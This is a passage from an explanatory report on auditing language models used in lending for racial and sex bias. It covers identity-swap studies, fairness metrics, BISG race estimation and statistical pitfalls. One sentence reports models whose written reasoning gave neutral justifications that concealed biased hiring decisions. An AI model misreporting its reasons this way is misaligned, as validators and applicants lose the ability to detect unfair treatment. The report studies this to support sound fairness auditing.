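With the basic prompt, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-tract version an average of 12.0 percentage points more often than the white-tract version. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted to finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the white-tract versions.

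These averages weight 15 combinations of state and group equally, although one has 44 pairs and another has 1,690. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers the average for Llama-3.1-8B to about 10.4 points, which is still large.

US lenders have to tell denied applicants the reasons for the decision, so the researchers also had the models choose from nine standard reasons. They then compared the reasons within pairs where the model had denied both versions. The table shows some of the larger differences.

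| Reason | Model | Tracts | Cited for minority-tract version | Cited for white-tract version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Llama-3.1-8B | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Credit history | Finance version of Llama | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Insufficient cash | Finance version of Llama | Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
| Incomplete application | Qwen2.5-7B | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
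| "Other" | Mistral-7B | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The credit-history result is the most revealing, because the prompt contained no information about anyone's credit history. The model's assessments must have been guesses, and they were worse for people from Black neighbourhoods. The collateral result is slightly more open to dispute, because a neighbourhood might affect a house's future sale price even though the ratio of loan to property value was the same in both versions.

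Mistral's results show why a validator should check reasons as well as decisions. In the Hispanic tracts of New York, Mistral denied the minority-tract and white-tract versions at the same rate, 20.9%. But it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for denying the minority-tract version and 2.6 for the white-tract version. It also cited "other" far more often for the minority-tract version. An applicant given that reason doesn't know whether to correct an error or pay down a debt before applying again.

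The models' reasons matched the lenders' poorly. Agarwal and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of reasons that the model and the lender shared by the number that either had given. If a lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the score would be one third. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, scores were usually slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though the lender had seen that version. Most of the extra reasons were therefore not ones the lender had given.

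### How far the neighbourhood results reach

The main weakness of Agarwal and colleagues' design is that the prompt states the tract's minority share as a percentage, which a lender has no good reason to give a model. The models did not have to infer anything about race from an address, so the test is more like one that states race than one that uses a realistic proxy. It does not show how the models would respond to a street name. The tract's income level also changed slightly within many pairs, which may explain a small part of the gaps.

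Lenders had denied every application in the study. Such applications are likely to be near or below the approval line, where a small influence can change a decision. The study can therefore show that a model treats weak applications unequally, but it cannot estimate the gap across all applicants. For example, if the gap is 12 points for the 10% of applications that resemble these and one point for the rest, the overall gap is only 2.1 points.

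The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and employment history, because the public data do not include them. Without them, a model may rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers acknowledge this, and Cook and Kazinnik's experiment suggests that adding financial detail can change a gap a lot, though not always in the same direction.

The models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and a lender would probably choose a stronger one. The researchers also sent all the prompts in a single format, which differed from the one used to train the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Every answer was readable, but the format may have affected how closely the models followed instructions.

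With thousands of pairs, chance is still a very poor explanation for the gaps in the two Llama models' results. These results are strong evidence that some models use a neighbourhood's racial make-up when they have it, but much weaker evidence about a well-designed lending system that runs on a current model.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In one study, Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" immediately before each question. The approval gap for stated race disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective, cutting the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%.

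Agarwal and colleagues tried three separate instructions to the model: be fair and obey the law, ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, and act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Finance version of Llama | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
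| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

No instruction helped all four models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved its gap, but telling it to act as an examiner widened the gap. All three instructions also changed the reasons Llama-3.1-8B gave, and it began to cite credit history more often for minority tracts.

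When told to obey the law, Qwen gave fewer reasons for denying applications from minority tracts than for denying the white-tract versions, but it cited "other" more often for the minority-tract applications in all 15 combinations of state and group. Across the four models, this instruction raised the number of combinations with a significant gap of this kind from 20 to 35 out of 60. The examiner instruction raised it to 29. The more specific instruction to ignore the neighbourhood did better on this measure, reducing it to 15.

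The two studies differed in too many ways to show why their results conflict. They used different models and signals. Bowen and colleagues also put the instruction next to the question, while Agarwal and colleagues put it in a separate opening message. Other evidence suggests that instructions are unreliable. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found only modest improvements on call transcripts. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions reduced hiring gaps in bare test prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

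Cook and Kazinnik argue that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal states to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the gaps by a third on average and by 70% at best. A lender can do this only with a model whose parameters it can access.

Leaving a tract's minority share out of the prompt is simpler than instructing the model to ignore it. A lender can go further by having the model extract only specified facts, such as income and debt, and using a fixed rule to make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty found that this lowered the overall flip rate for seven of nine models, with a median reduction of 49% across all nine. It raised the rate for GPT-5.2 from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because that model extracted the facts inconsistently. Whichever remedy it chooses, the lender should run the same pairs before and after the change and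 compare approvals, prices and reasons.

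## Tests that compare outcomes between groups

A lender can pass a name test and still wrongly refuse far more self-employed applicants than salaried ones, as an earlier example showed. Applicants also differ in other ways, such as writing in a second language or sending photographs of bank statements instead of digital files. To find out whether a model handles these differences badly, a validator has to compare outcomes between groups of the lender's real applicants.

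Lenders compared outcomes between groups long before they used language models. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders make these comparisons. Lenders covered by fair-lending law had formal testing procedures, but the details varied widely, partly because regulators had not set exact measures or thresholds. One engineer doubted they had ever seen two institutions test the same way. The researchers did not interview anyone from smaller institutions.

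### Four measures and how they conflict

The *adverse impact ratio* is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 48% of group B and 64% of group A, the ratio is 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75. Under US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and some analysts use the same threshold for lending. When approvals are common, the ratio can be close to 1 even if refusal rates differ widely. For example, approval rates of 96% and 98% give a ratio of 0.98, although the lender refuses the first group twice as often.

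The *standardised mean difference* suits models that produce a score:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar x_B - \bar x_A}{s}$$

Here $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$ are the groups' average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If a model rates applicants out of 100, and group A averages 62 and group B averages 68 with a standard deviation of 15, the difference is −0.4. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, this measure doesn't depend on the lender's cutoff.

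*Error rates by group* show how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, or approves people who then default. *Calibration by group* compares predicted risk with actual risk. If the model gives some applicants a 10% chance of default, about 10% of those applicants in each group should default.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. The model labels each applicant low risk (a 10% chance of default) or high risk (40%), and these probabilities are accurate for both groups. It labels 640 people in group A and 480 in group B low risk. The table compares two policies. Under the first, the lender approves only low-risk applicants. Under the second, it also approves 160 high-risk applicants from group B to equalise the approval rates.

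| | Group A | Group B, same rule | Group B, equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 64% | 48% | 64% |
| Adverse impact ratio | – | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 27% | 42% | 29% |
| Approved borrowers who default | 10% | 10% | 17.5% |

When the lender applies the same rule to both groups, the model is perfectly calibrated and approved borrowers default equally often, but the lender refuses far more of group B's good applicants. Equalizing approval rates almost removes that difference but makes default rates differ between the groups. It also requires the lender to treat high-risk applicants differently by group.

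A better model can reduce these conflicts but seldom removes them. Suppose applicants in two groups would default at different rates overall, but approved borrowers in both groups default at the same rate, above zero. The lender must then refuse different shares of the two groups' applicants who would have repaid, approve different shares of those who would default, or both.

Error rates are usually the best place to start when testing a language model that reads documents. A person can check the income that the model extracted for both approved and refused applicants, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

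### An audit of 79,000 loans

Even default rates among approved borrowers can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 3% and most in another 8%, the second group will default more often, although both faced the same rule.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared profits instead. It used data on 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform funded in 2019, including every variable the platform used to judge risk. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have earned about the same return. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, and loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

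The platform had therefore charged Black borrowers and men less for their risk than it charged others. It did not intend to earn less from them, since its target returns for these groups were among the highest. The pattern also remained in estimates that assumed every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested, so shopping around for better offers does not explain it.

The most likely cause is poor calibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and sex corrected these errors, making the model fairer by calibration, but would have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points, making it less fair by approval rates. US law also forbids lenders to use such a model.

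Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the two models scored 0.665 and 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The audit covers only pricing, because comparing profits cannot detect good applicants whom the lender refused.

### Which differences to allow for

A lender whose adverse impact ratio is 0.75 usually replies that the groups have different finances. Suppose 60% of group A but only 30% of group B have high credit scores. Among high scorers, the lender approves 80% of group A and 76% of group B. Among low scorers, it approves 40% of group A and 36% of group B. The overall approval rates are then 64% and 48%. Credit scores explain 12 points of this 16-point gap, and the other four remain between people with similar scores.

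Regression does the same for many factors at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,G + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_kx_k$$

$p$ is the probability of approval, $G$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and the $x$s are credit factors such as debt and income. If $b$ is negative, group B applicants have lower odds of approval than group A applicants with the same recorded factors.

The dispute is over which factors belong in the formula. If the validator leaves out something that predicts default and differs between the groups, $b$ will make a difference in risk look like bias by the lender. But $b$ will not include bias that comes through a factor the validator controls for. For example, a language model that rates the quality of business plans might give lower ratings to those in non-standard English. Controlling for that rating could remove the last four points of the gap, even though the rating caused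 them.

Coots and colleagues point out a more basic limit of the regression. If a model never uses race, and the validator controls for every input the model does use, the regression will correctly find no direct effect of race, however badly the model misjudges one group's risk.

A sensible rule is to control for facts that predict repayment and that a person has checked against the applicant's documents, but not for anything the model wrote. If people disagree about a factor, the validator can report the gap between groups with and without controlling for it.

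### Estimating race from name and address

US lenders record race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other loans. They usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname $s$ in area $g$, the probability of belonging to group $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid g)\,P(s \mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r' \mid g)\,P(s \mid r')}$$

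Suppose an area is 20% Black and 80% white, and 0.2% of Black people and 0.05% of white people have a certain surname. For someone in the area with that surname, the calculation gives a probability of being Black of (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 50%.

*STRATA* (2025) cites an overall accuracy for BISG in the low to mid 80 per cent range and notes that it often misclassifies members of minorities in affluent areas as white. BISG also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that this assumption is false and leads to systematic errors. Census data cause further errors, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

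Even correct race probabilities can produce a wrong estimate of the disparity. A common method counts someone with a 90% probability of being Black as nine tenths of a Black applicant and one tenth of a white one. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 90% probability of being Black, another 1,000 each have a 10% probability, and all those who aren't Black are white. If the lender approves 48% of Black and 64% of white applicants in each group, it approves 49.6% of the first group and 62.4% of the second. The method then estimates approval rates of 50.9% for Black applicants and 61.1% for white applicants. This gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.75, so the lender would wrongly appear to clear the 0.8 threshold.

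The cause is that each thousand mixes the two races, and the method spreads the mixture's average over both. The remedy is to solve for the two rates that would produce the observed averages:

$$0.9\,b + 0.1\,w = 49.6 \qquad\qquad 0.1\,b + 0.9\,w = 62.4$$

The solution is $b$ = 48 and $w$ = 64. With many applicants, a regression of approvals on the probabilities does the same.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) tested ways of estimating this disparity on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023, for which the applicants' race was known. The true ratio of Black to white approval rates was 0.869. The common method typically missed it by 10.6 percentage points, while regression, with population figures adjusted for applicants' incomes, missed it by 2.2. The adjustment mattered because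 Hispanic people made up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of the applicants.

The researchers work at a company that sells lending software. Their data contained no surnames, so they simulated surnames in a way that suited their method. Regression also fails if an address affects approval for reasons other than race. When the researchers simulated a very large effect of this kind, around 30 points, regression did worse than the simpler methods. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a related correction that relies mainly on surnames.

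Real loan data also suggest that common errors in predicting race make disparities look smaller. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that these errors reduced the measured gap in small-business loan approval rates by 43%. A lender that also offers mortgages can check its predictions against the race it records for mortgage applicants, though those applicants tend to be richer than its other customers.

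BISG does not estimate disability or dialect, either of which could affect how accurately a language model interprets someone's words. Black and colleagues heard that lenders mostly test for race and sex, even though the law covers more characteristics. For other groups, a validator may have to ask a sample of customers to volunteer the information where the law allows it.

### Omissions, tone and errors in generated text

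The validator has to turn a credit memo's text into numbers because a memo has no approval rate. To measure omissions, reviewers first read the applicant's documents and list the facts a credit officer would need, then check which of those facts appear in the memo. The omission rate is the share of listed facts that the memo leaves out.

Reviewers should count omitted favourable and unfavourable facts separately. Suppose each file contains equal numbers of both. The memos on group A omit 10% of each kind, while the memos on group B omit 14% of favourable facts and 6% of unfavourable ones. The overall omission rate is 10% for both groups, but credit officers get a worse impression of group B.

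Validators need to split false statements in the same way, because an invented default does more harm than an invented year of experience. Memo length is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a longer file usually needs a longer memo. Differences between groups are more meaningful when the memos cover files of similar length and complexity.

Differences in tone are the hardest to judge, because a memo on a struggling business should sound worse than one on a thriving business. The validator should therefore compare memos on applicants from different groups who have similar finances. Reviewers can also count how often memos use doubtful wording for facts that the documents prove, such as "claims to have repaid" instead of "repaid".

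*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* shows why a negative tone doesn't necessarily mean worse treatment. Google's Gemma wrote summaries of care notes that were more negative about men than about women. It also mentioned men's health problems more often and more directly, which could help men get care. Meta's Llama 3 showed neither of these differences. In a credit memo, the same directness about a problem could count against the applicant.

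A summary can omit information because of where it appears in the source. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that models gave too little space to people who spoke in the middle of European Parliament debates. Summarising in stages reduced this problem but revealed differences between political parties. Summaries of loan files could have a similar effect on one group if its applicants more often have to explain an irregular income in a letter halfway through the file. A validator can test for this by moving the letter to the front.

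A difference between groups can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) studied summaries of interviews about people's lives and found statistically significant but often small shifts related to the speakers' race and sex. It concludes that some of the models it tested may still be good enough to use.

Reading summaries one at a time is a poor way to find such patterns. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) has a category for bias related to a speaker's identity, but none of its 192 pairs of conversations and summaries contained an example.

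Automated judges are a doubtful substitute for human reviewers here. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on notes of simulated medical consultations and describes them as blind to omissions. A validator can at least give the judge the reviewers' list of facts and ask about each one, so that it has specific facts to check for.

### Searching for weak segments

A validator who does not know which applicants the model serves badly can search for them. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend breaking performance down by known variables, such as loan type, and then by clusters of similar cases. The validator next looks for values associated with the errors, such as credit scores below 500. For text, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest measuring performance within clusters of embeddings.

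When a validator searches many clusters of files for those where a model performs poorly, the worst cluster often looks bad by chance. Suppose the model makes errors in 10% of files of every kind, and the validator checks 50 files in each of 40 clusters. There is about a 63% chance that at least one cluster will show an error rate of 20% or more. The validator therefore has to check a fresh sample from any suspicious cluster before concluding that the model is weak there.

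A confirmed weakness on one type of document can explain a disparity between groups. Suppose the model misreads 20% of photographed bank statements and 8% of digital ones. If 30% of group B and 10% of group A send photographs, and the rest send digital statements, the model misreads 11.6% of group B's statements and 9.2% of group A's. Better software for reading photographs could close the gap without the lender knowing anyone's race.

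### What bias benchmarks can show

Public benchmarks are cheaper than any of these comparisons. The oldest kind is the word-association test, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite versions from 2017 and 2019 as options for validators. For each name, the test computes how much closer its embedding lies to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. If $s(w)$ is that difference for name $w$, the result for two sets of names, $X$ and $Y$, is

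$$d = \frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ over } X - \text{mean of } s \text{ over } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all names}}$$

If the averages are 0.10 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10, $d$ is 1.2, a strong association. But $d$ measures only associations, and in Abdullah X's surname experiment, models with strong associations could still score applicants almost identically.

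Few benchmarks deal with finance. As late as March 2026, *Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (2026) described itself as among the first studies to test financial models explicitly for demographic fairness. It tested them on sentiment analysis, or judging whether a text is positive or negative, which is a very different task from judging a borrower.

*FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a task closer to lending. It gives a model customer records from a German credit dataset published in 1994 and asks whether each customer will default. The researchers then change the customer's age, sex or race and check whether the answer changes. This is an identity swap, so it has the same limitations as the tests in the previous section.

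Fin-R1, a small model adapted to finance, gave the best combination of correct and stable answers among the 11 models. Llama 4 was unstable. Hu and colleagues report that models which reason at length before answering did worse, and suggest that reasoning draws attention to personal details. But they also class Fin-R1 as a reasoning model, so their best result contradicts this pattern. They ran models at a temperature of 0.8 where they could, and at that setting some answers would have changed even without a swap.

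Another FinTrust task tests whether models favour buying shares in some industries over others. The average difference between industries ranged from 0.17 standard deviations for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.18 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are hard to compare because the researchers used the models' word probabilities where available and counts of "buy" answers for the other models.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, reviewed research on responsible generative AI and found many benchmarks for bias, but most were fixed sets of questions tied to one task, which limits their use in audits. A good score shows that a model avoided certain mistakes on certain texts, but very little about a lending system, which has its own prompts, retrieved documents and applicants. A bad score on a task like FinTrust's is more useful, because it gives the validator a specific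 fault to look for in the lender's files.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

Once a validator has confirmed a disparity, the lender can look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why this is often possible. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so one may approve more people from a disadvantaged group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases.

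Black and colleagues interviewed staff at lenders, most of whom relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which developers remove one input at a time and retrain the model. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models, which can often reconstruct the missing input from the others. A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, proposes comparing families of models before adjusting any one of them.

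A lender that uses a language model can vary the base model, the prompt, the documents the system retrieves and the software that reads them. Suppose the current system reads income correctly in 95.0% of files and leads to an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. A version with different document-reading software scores 94.6% and 0.84, and a version with another base model scores 91% and 0.88. A lender willing to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy would choose the version with the new software.

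Many lenders accept no loss of accuracy. Interviewees described modellers who rejected an alternative model because of a tiny drop. One vendor objected that the same lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. This is a good argument, because a lender that tolerates a decline of that size when it happens by itself can hardly reject a smaller one that reduces a disparity.

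A large search can also find an alternative that only looks fairer. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a measured ratio of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03. If 1,000 alternatives all had a true ratio of 0.75 and their errors were independent, the highest measured ratio would be about 0.85. Alternatives tested on the same applicants have correlated errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but the lender should still measure its final choice on applicants not used in the search. It should also check every other group, since reducing one disparity can widen another.

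Lenders often keep data on race away from developers because they fear that using it to build a model would count as disparate treatment. Some developers learn only that their model failed the test and have to guess what to change. One lender gives developers a tool that estimates disparity without showing anyone's race, and limits how often they can run it so they can't infer the hidden data. Other lenders use group data only to choose among finished models, which their lawyers consider safer. Even when developers find a model with less disparity, the fair-lending team can usually only recommend it, and executives may keep the original and accept the legal risk.

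## When a bias test gives the wrong answer

Audits that use nearly the same method have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of how language models treat people of different races and sexes. In four, models disadvantaged women or minorities; in two, models favoured them; and in two, the direction varied between groups. One of the first four, *What's in a Name?* (2024), found significant disparities in most of the situations it tested. But Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models in September 2026 and found no significant gaps.

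These studies differ in their models, files, identity signals and questions, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters. Studies that change one feature at a time give better evidence.

### Models, prompts and signals

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to offer candidates a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-associated names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured them, and nine favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.0 points. Seven of those nine results remained significant after correction for testing 14 models. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show whether other models of that time favoured white-associated names.

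The amount of detail in the prompt can matter as much. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that showed almost no racial or gender gap on bare hiring prompts. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black or female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications for these decisions, so a validator could not have found the bias by reading it.

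A name test can also find no gap because the model doesn't connect the name with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to infer users' race from the prompts used in their bias tests. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only 9% to 36% when it gave a name, depending on the list of names. These figures are a rough guide, because a model may detect a signal and still not give a guess. A model's answers can also change with a signal even when it doesn't infer race from that signal. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, but its answers changed more with the dialect than those of the other two models.

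For race, a test with only one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals on the direction of bias 32% of the time. This figure measures disagreement between signals, not how often a single-signal test is wrong, because the majority could also be wrong.

### Rating one applicant or ranking several

Lukk attributes the conflicting audit results to the format of the question. The study gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names associated with different groups. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions lower than white claimants, and the study found no measurable effect for Black claimants.

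Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They took 12 invented files in each field from Morla and colleagues and put each file under 40 names. They tested three closed models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open ones (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). Each model rated single files, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked files in groups of four, with ties allowed. The study used 40,726 requests, including side experiments.

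The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared white applicants with Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and men with women. None of the 36 was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The main test also found no significant reversal between rating and ranking in the result for Black job applicants.

| Outcome | Black applicants compared with white applicants | 95% interval |
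|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.045 points | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.003 points | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Hiring, yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Hiring, ranking of four | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

### False alarms from many comparisons

The first two intervals in the table lie above zero. If either had come from the study's only test, it would have counted as a significant advantage for Black applicants. But the study ran 36 tests. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one result is significant at the 5% level by chance is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%.

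The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of the results that pass should be false alarms.

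Suppose a validator makes ten comparisons, and five of them have p-values below 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | Yes, because rank 3 passes |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.025 | No |

Bonferroni would keep only the first result.

Correcting for multiple tests can also discard a real difference. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the lending rating result has a p-value of about 0.002, by a standard calculation from its confidence interval. With 36 tests, the smallest p-value must be 0.0014 or less to be significant after correction, so this result narrowly fails. The researchers accept that their data would also fit a small, consistent advantage for Black applicants in ratings.

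The result of a bias test depends on which comparisons the validator groups together when correcting for multiple testing. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports 1,386 comparisons across 24 combinations of model and settings. None was statistically significant after correction across the whole set. A few were significant after correction within a single model, and all of those favoured Black patients. A validator should therefore choose the grouping before seeing the results.

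### What a null result can rule out

A non-significant result means that chance could explain the difference, but it does not show that there is no difference. In a smaller experiment with four open models, Young and Matthews again found no significant differences, but they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids.

A validator needs an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. The validator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. Suppose a lender sets a margin of one percentage point and tests pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The decision differs in 9% of pairs, equally often in each direction, so the measured gap is zero. With 1,000 pairs, the interval is ±1.6 points, so a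 gap that matters is still possible. With 5,000 pairs, it is ±0.7 points, and the lender can claim equivalence.

Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their margins: 0.09 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In all three fields, they could rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's. Their first hiring rankings were too imprecise, so they added 600 groups of applications, a decision they report making after seeing the first result. The combined estimate was +0.008 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.036 to 0.052, which is inside the margin.

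The lending rankings can't support the same conclusion. Their standard error was 0.047 positions, so the 90% interval extends 0.077 positions on either side of the estimate. That is wider than the 0.067 margin, so no result could have shown equivalence. The detection floor is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 0.13 positions. If models ranked Black loan applicants 0.067 positions lower, this test would have detected it only about 30% of the time, even without the correction for multiple tests. Lowering the floor to 0.067 would take roughly four times as many groups. A lender that uses a model to decide which applications staff read first therefore can't rely on this study to rule out a penalty of 0.067 positions.

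Researchers can also check a null result by adding a *planted disparity*, an unfairness of known size, and seeing whether their analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated the disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19. It estimated those of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero, so the method was unreliable at about the size in dispute. This check tests only the analysis of the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models noticed the names.

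Flip rates are an especially poor basis for a claim of fairness. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a medical model repeatedly on unchanged cases, and 8.7% of pairs of runs gave different decisions. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The researchers also worked out how an identity effect changes the flip rate. If a model approves one version of a file with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, the expected flip rate is

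$$\underbrace{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}_{\text{inconsistency}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{effect of identity}}$$

Suppose the model approves the white version of a borderline file in 60% of runs and the minority version in 50%. Inconsistency alone gives a flip rate of 49%, and the ten-point gap raises it to only 50%, so a validator who compared the two rates would see almost no sign of bias. Basu and Chakraborty found that identity swaps changed 2.2% of decisions, compared with about 5% for trivial edits, and inferred that models' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. Flip rates alone don't support that conclusion. The validator also has to check whether the changed decisions mostly go against one group, as McNemar's test does.

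### Order, wording and unequal files

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions, more than the 0.067-position penalty that Lukk reported for Asian claimants. If a test always listed the white applicant first, order alone could create a false penalty for everyone else. The researchers avoided this by putting each group in each position equally often. Their title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, slightly overstates their findings, because the difference between the order effect and the largest demographic effect could be due to chance. Order may matter more in longer lists, since *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shifted towards earlier options as the number of options grew.

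The wording of a prompt can also change the result of a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with particular physical features. Mentioning gender in the prompt made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers made small changes to prompts from earlier studies, the measured bias often shifted or reversed.

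*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rewording a task without changing its meaning caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as running the same prompt again. That audit measured success at using software tools, not fairness. A new wording can change everyone's scores without changing the gap between groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the hiring prompt in two ways, the racial gap stayed almost the same.

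At first, however, one of the rewordings seemed to create a large penalty of 0.32 rating points for Black applicants. This happened because the researchers' fixed schedule for assigning names matched each file with only some of the names, and weaker files got Black-associated names more often. Even under the original wording, files with Black-associated names averaged 2.96 and those with white-associated names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same files, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points.

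A validator can catch this mistake by having the model score every file with the name left out, then comparing the average scores of the files assigned to each group. The check matters most when a test uses only some of the files, because part of a balanced design can be unbalanced.

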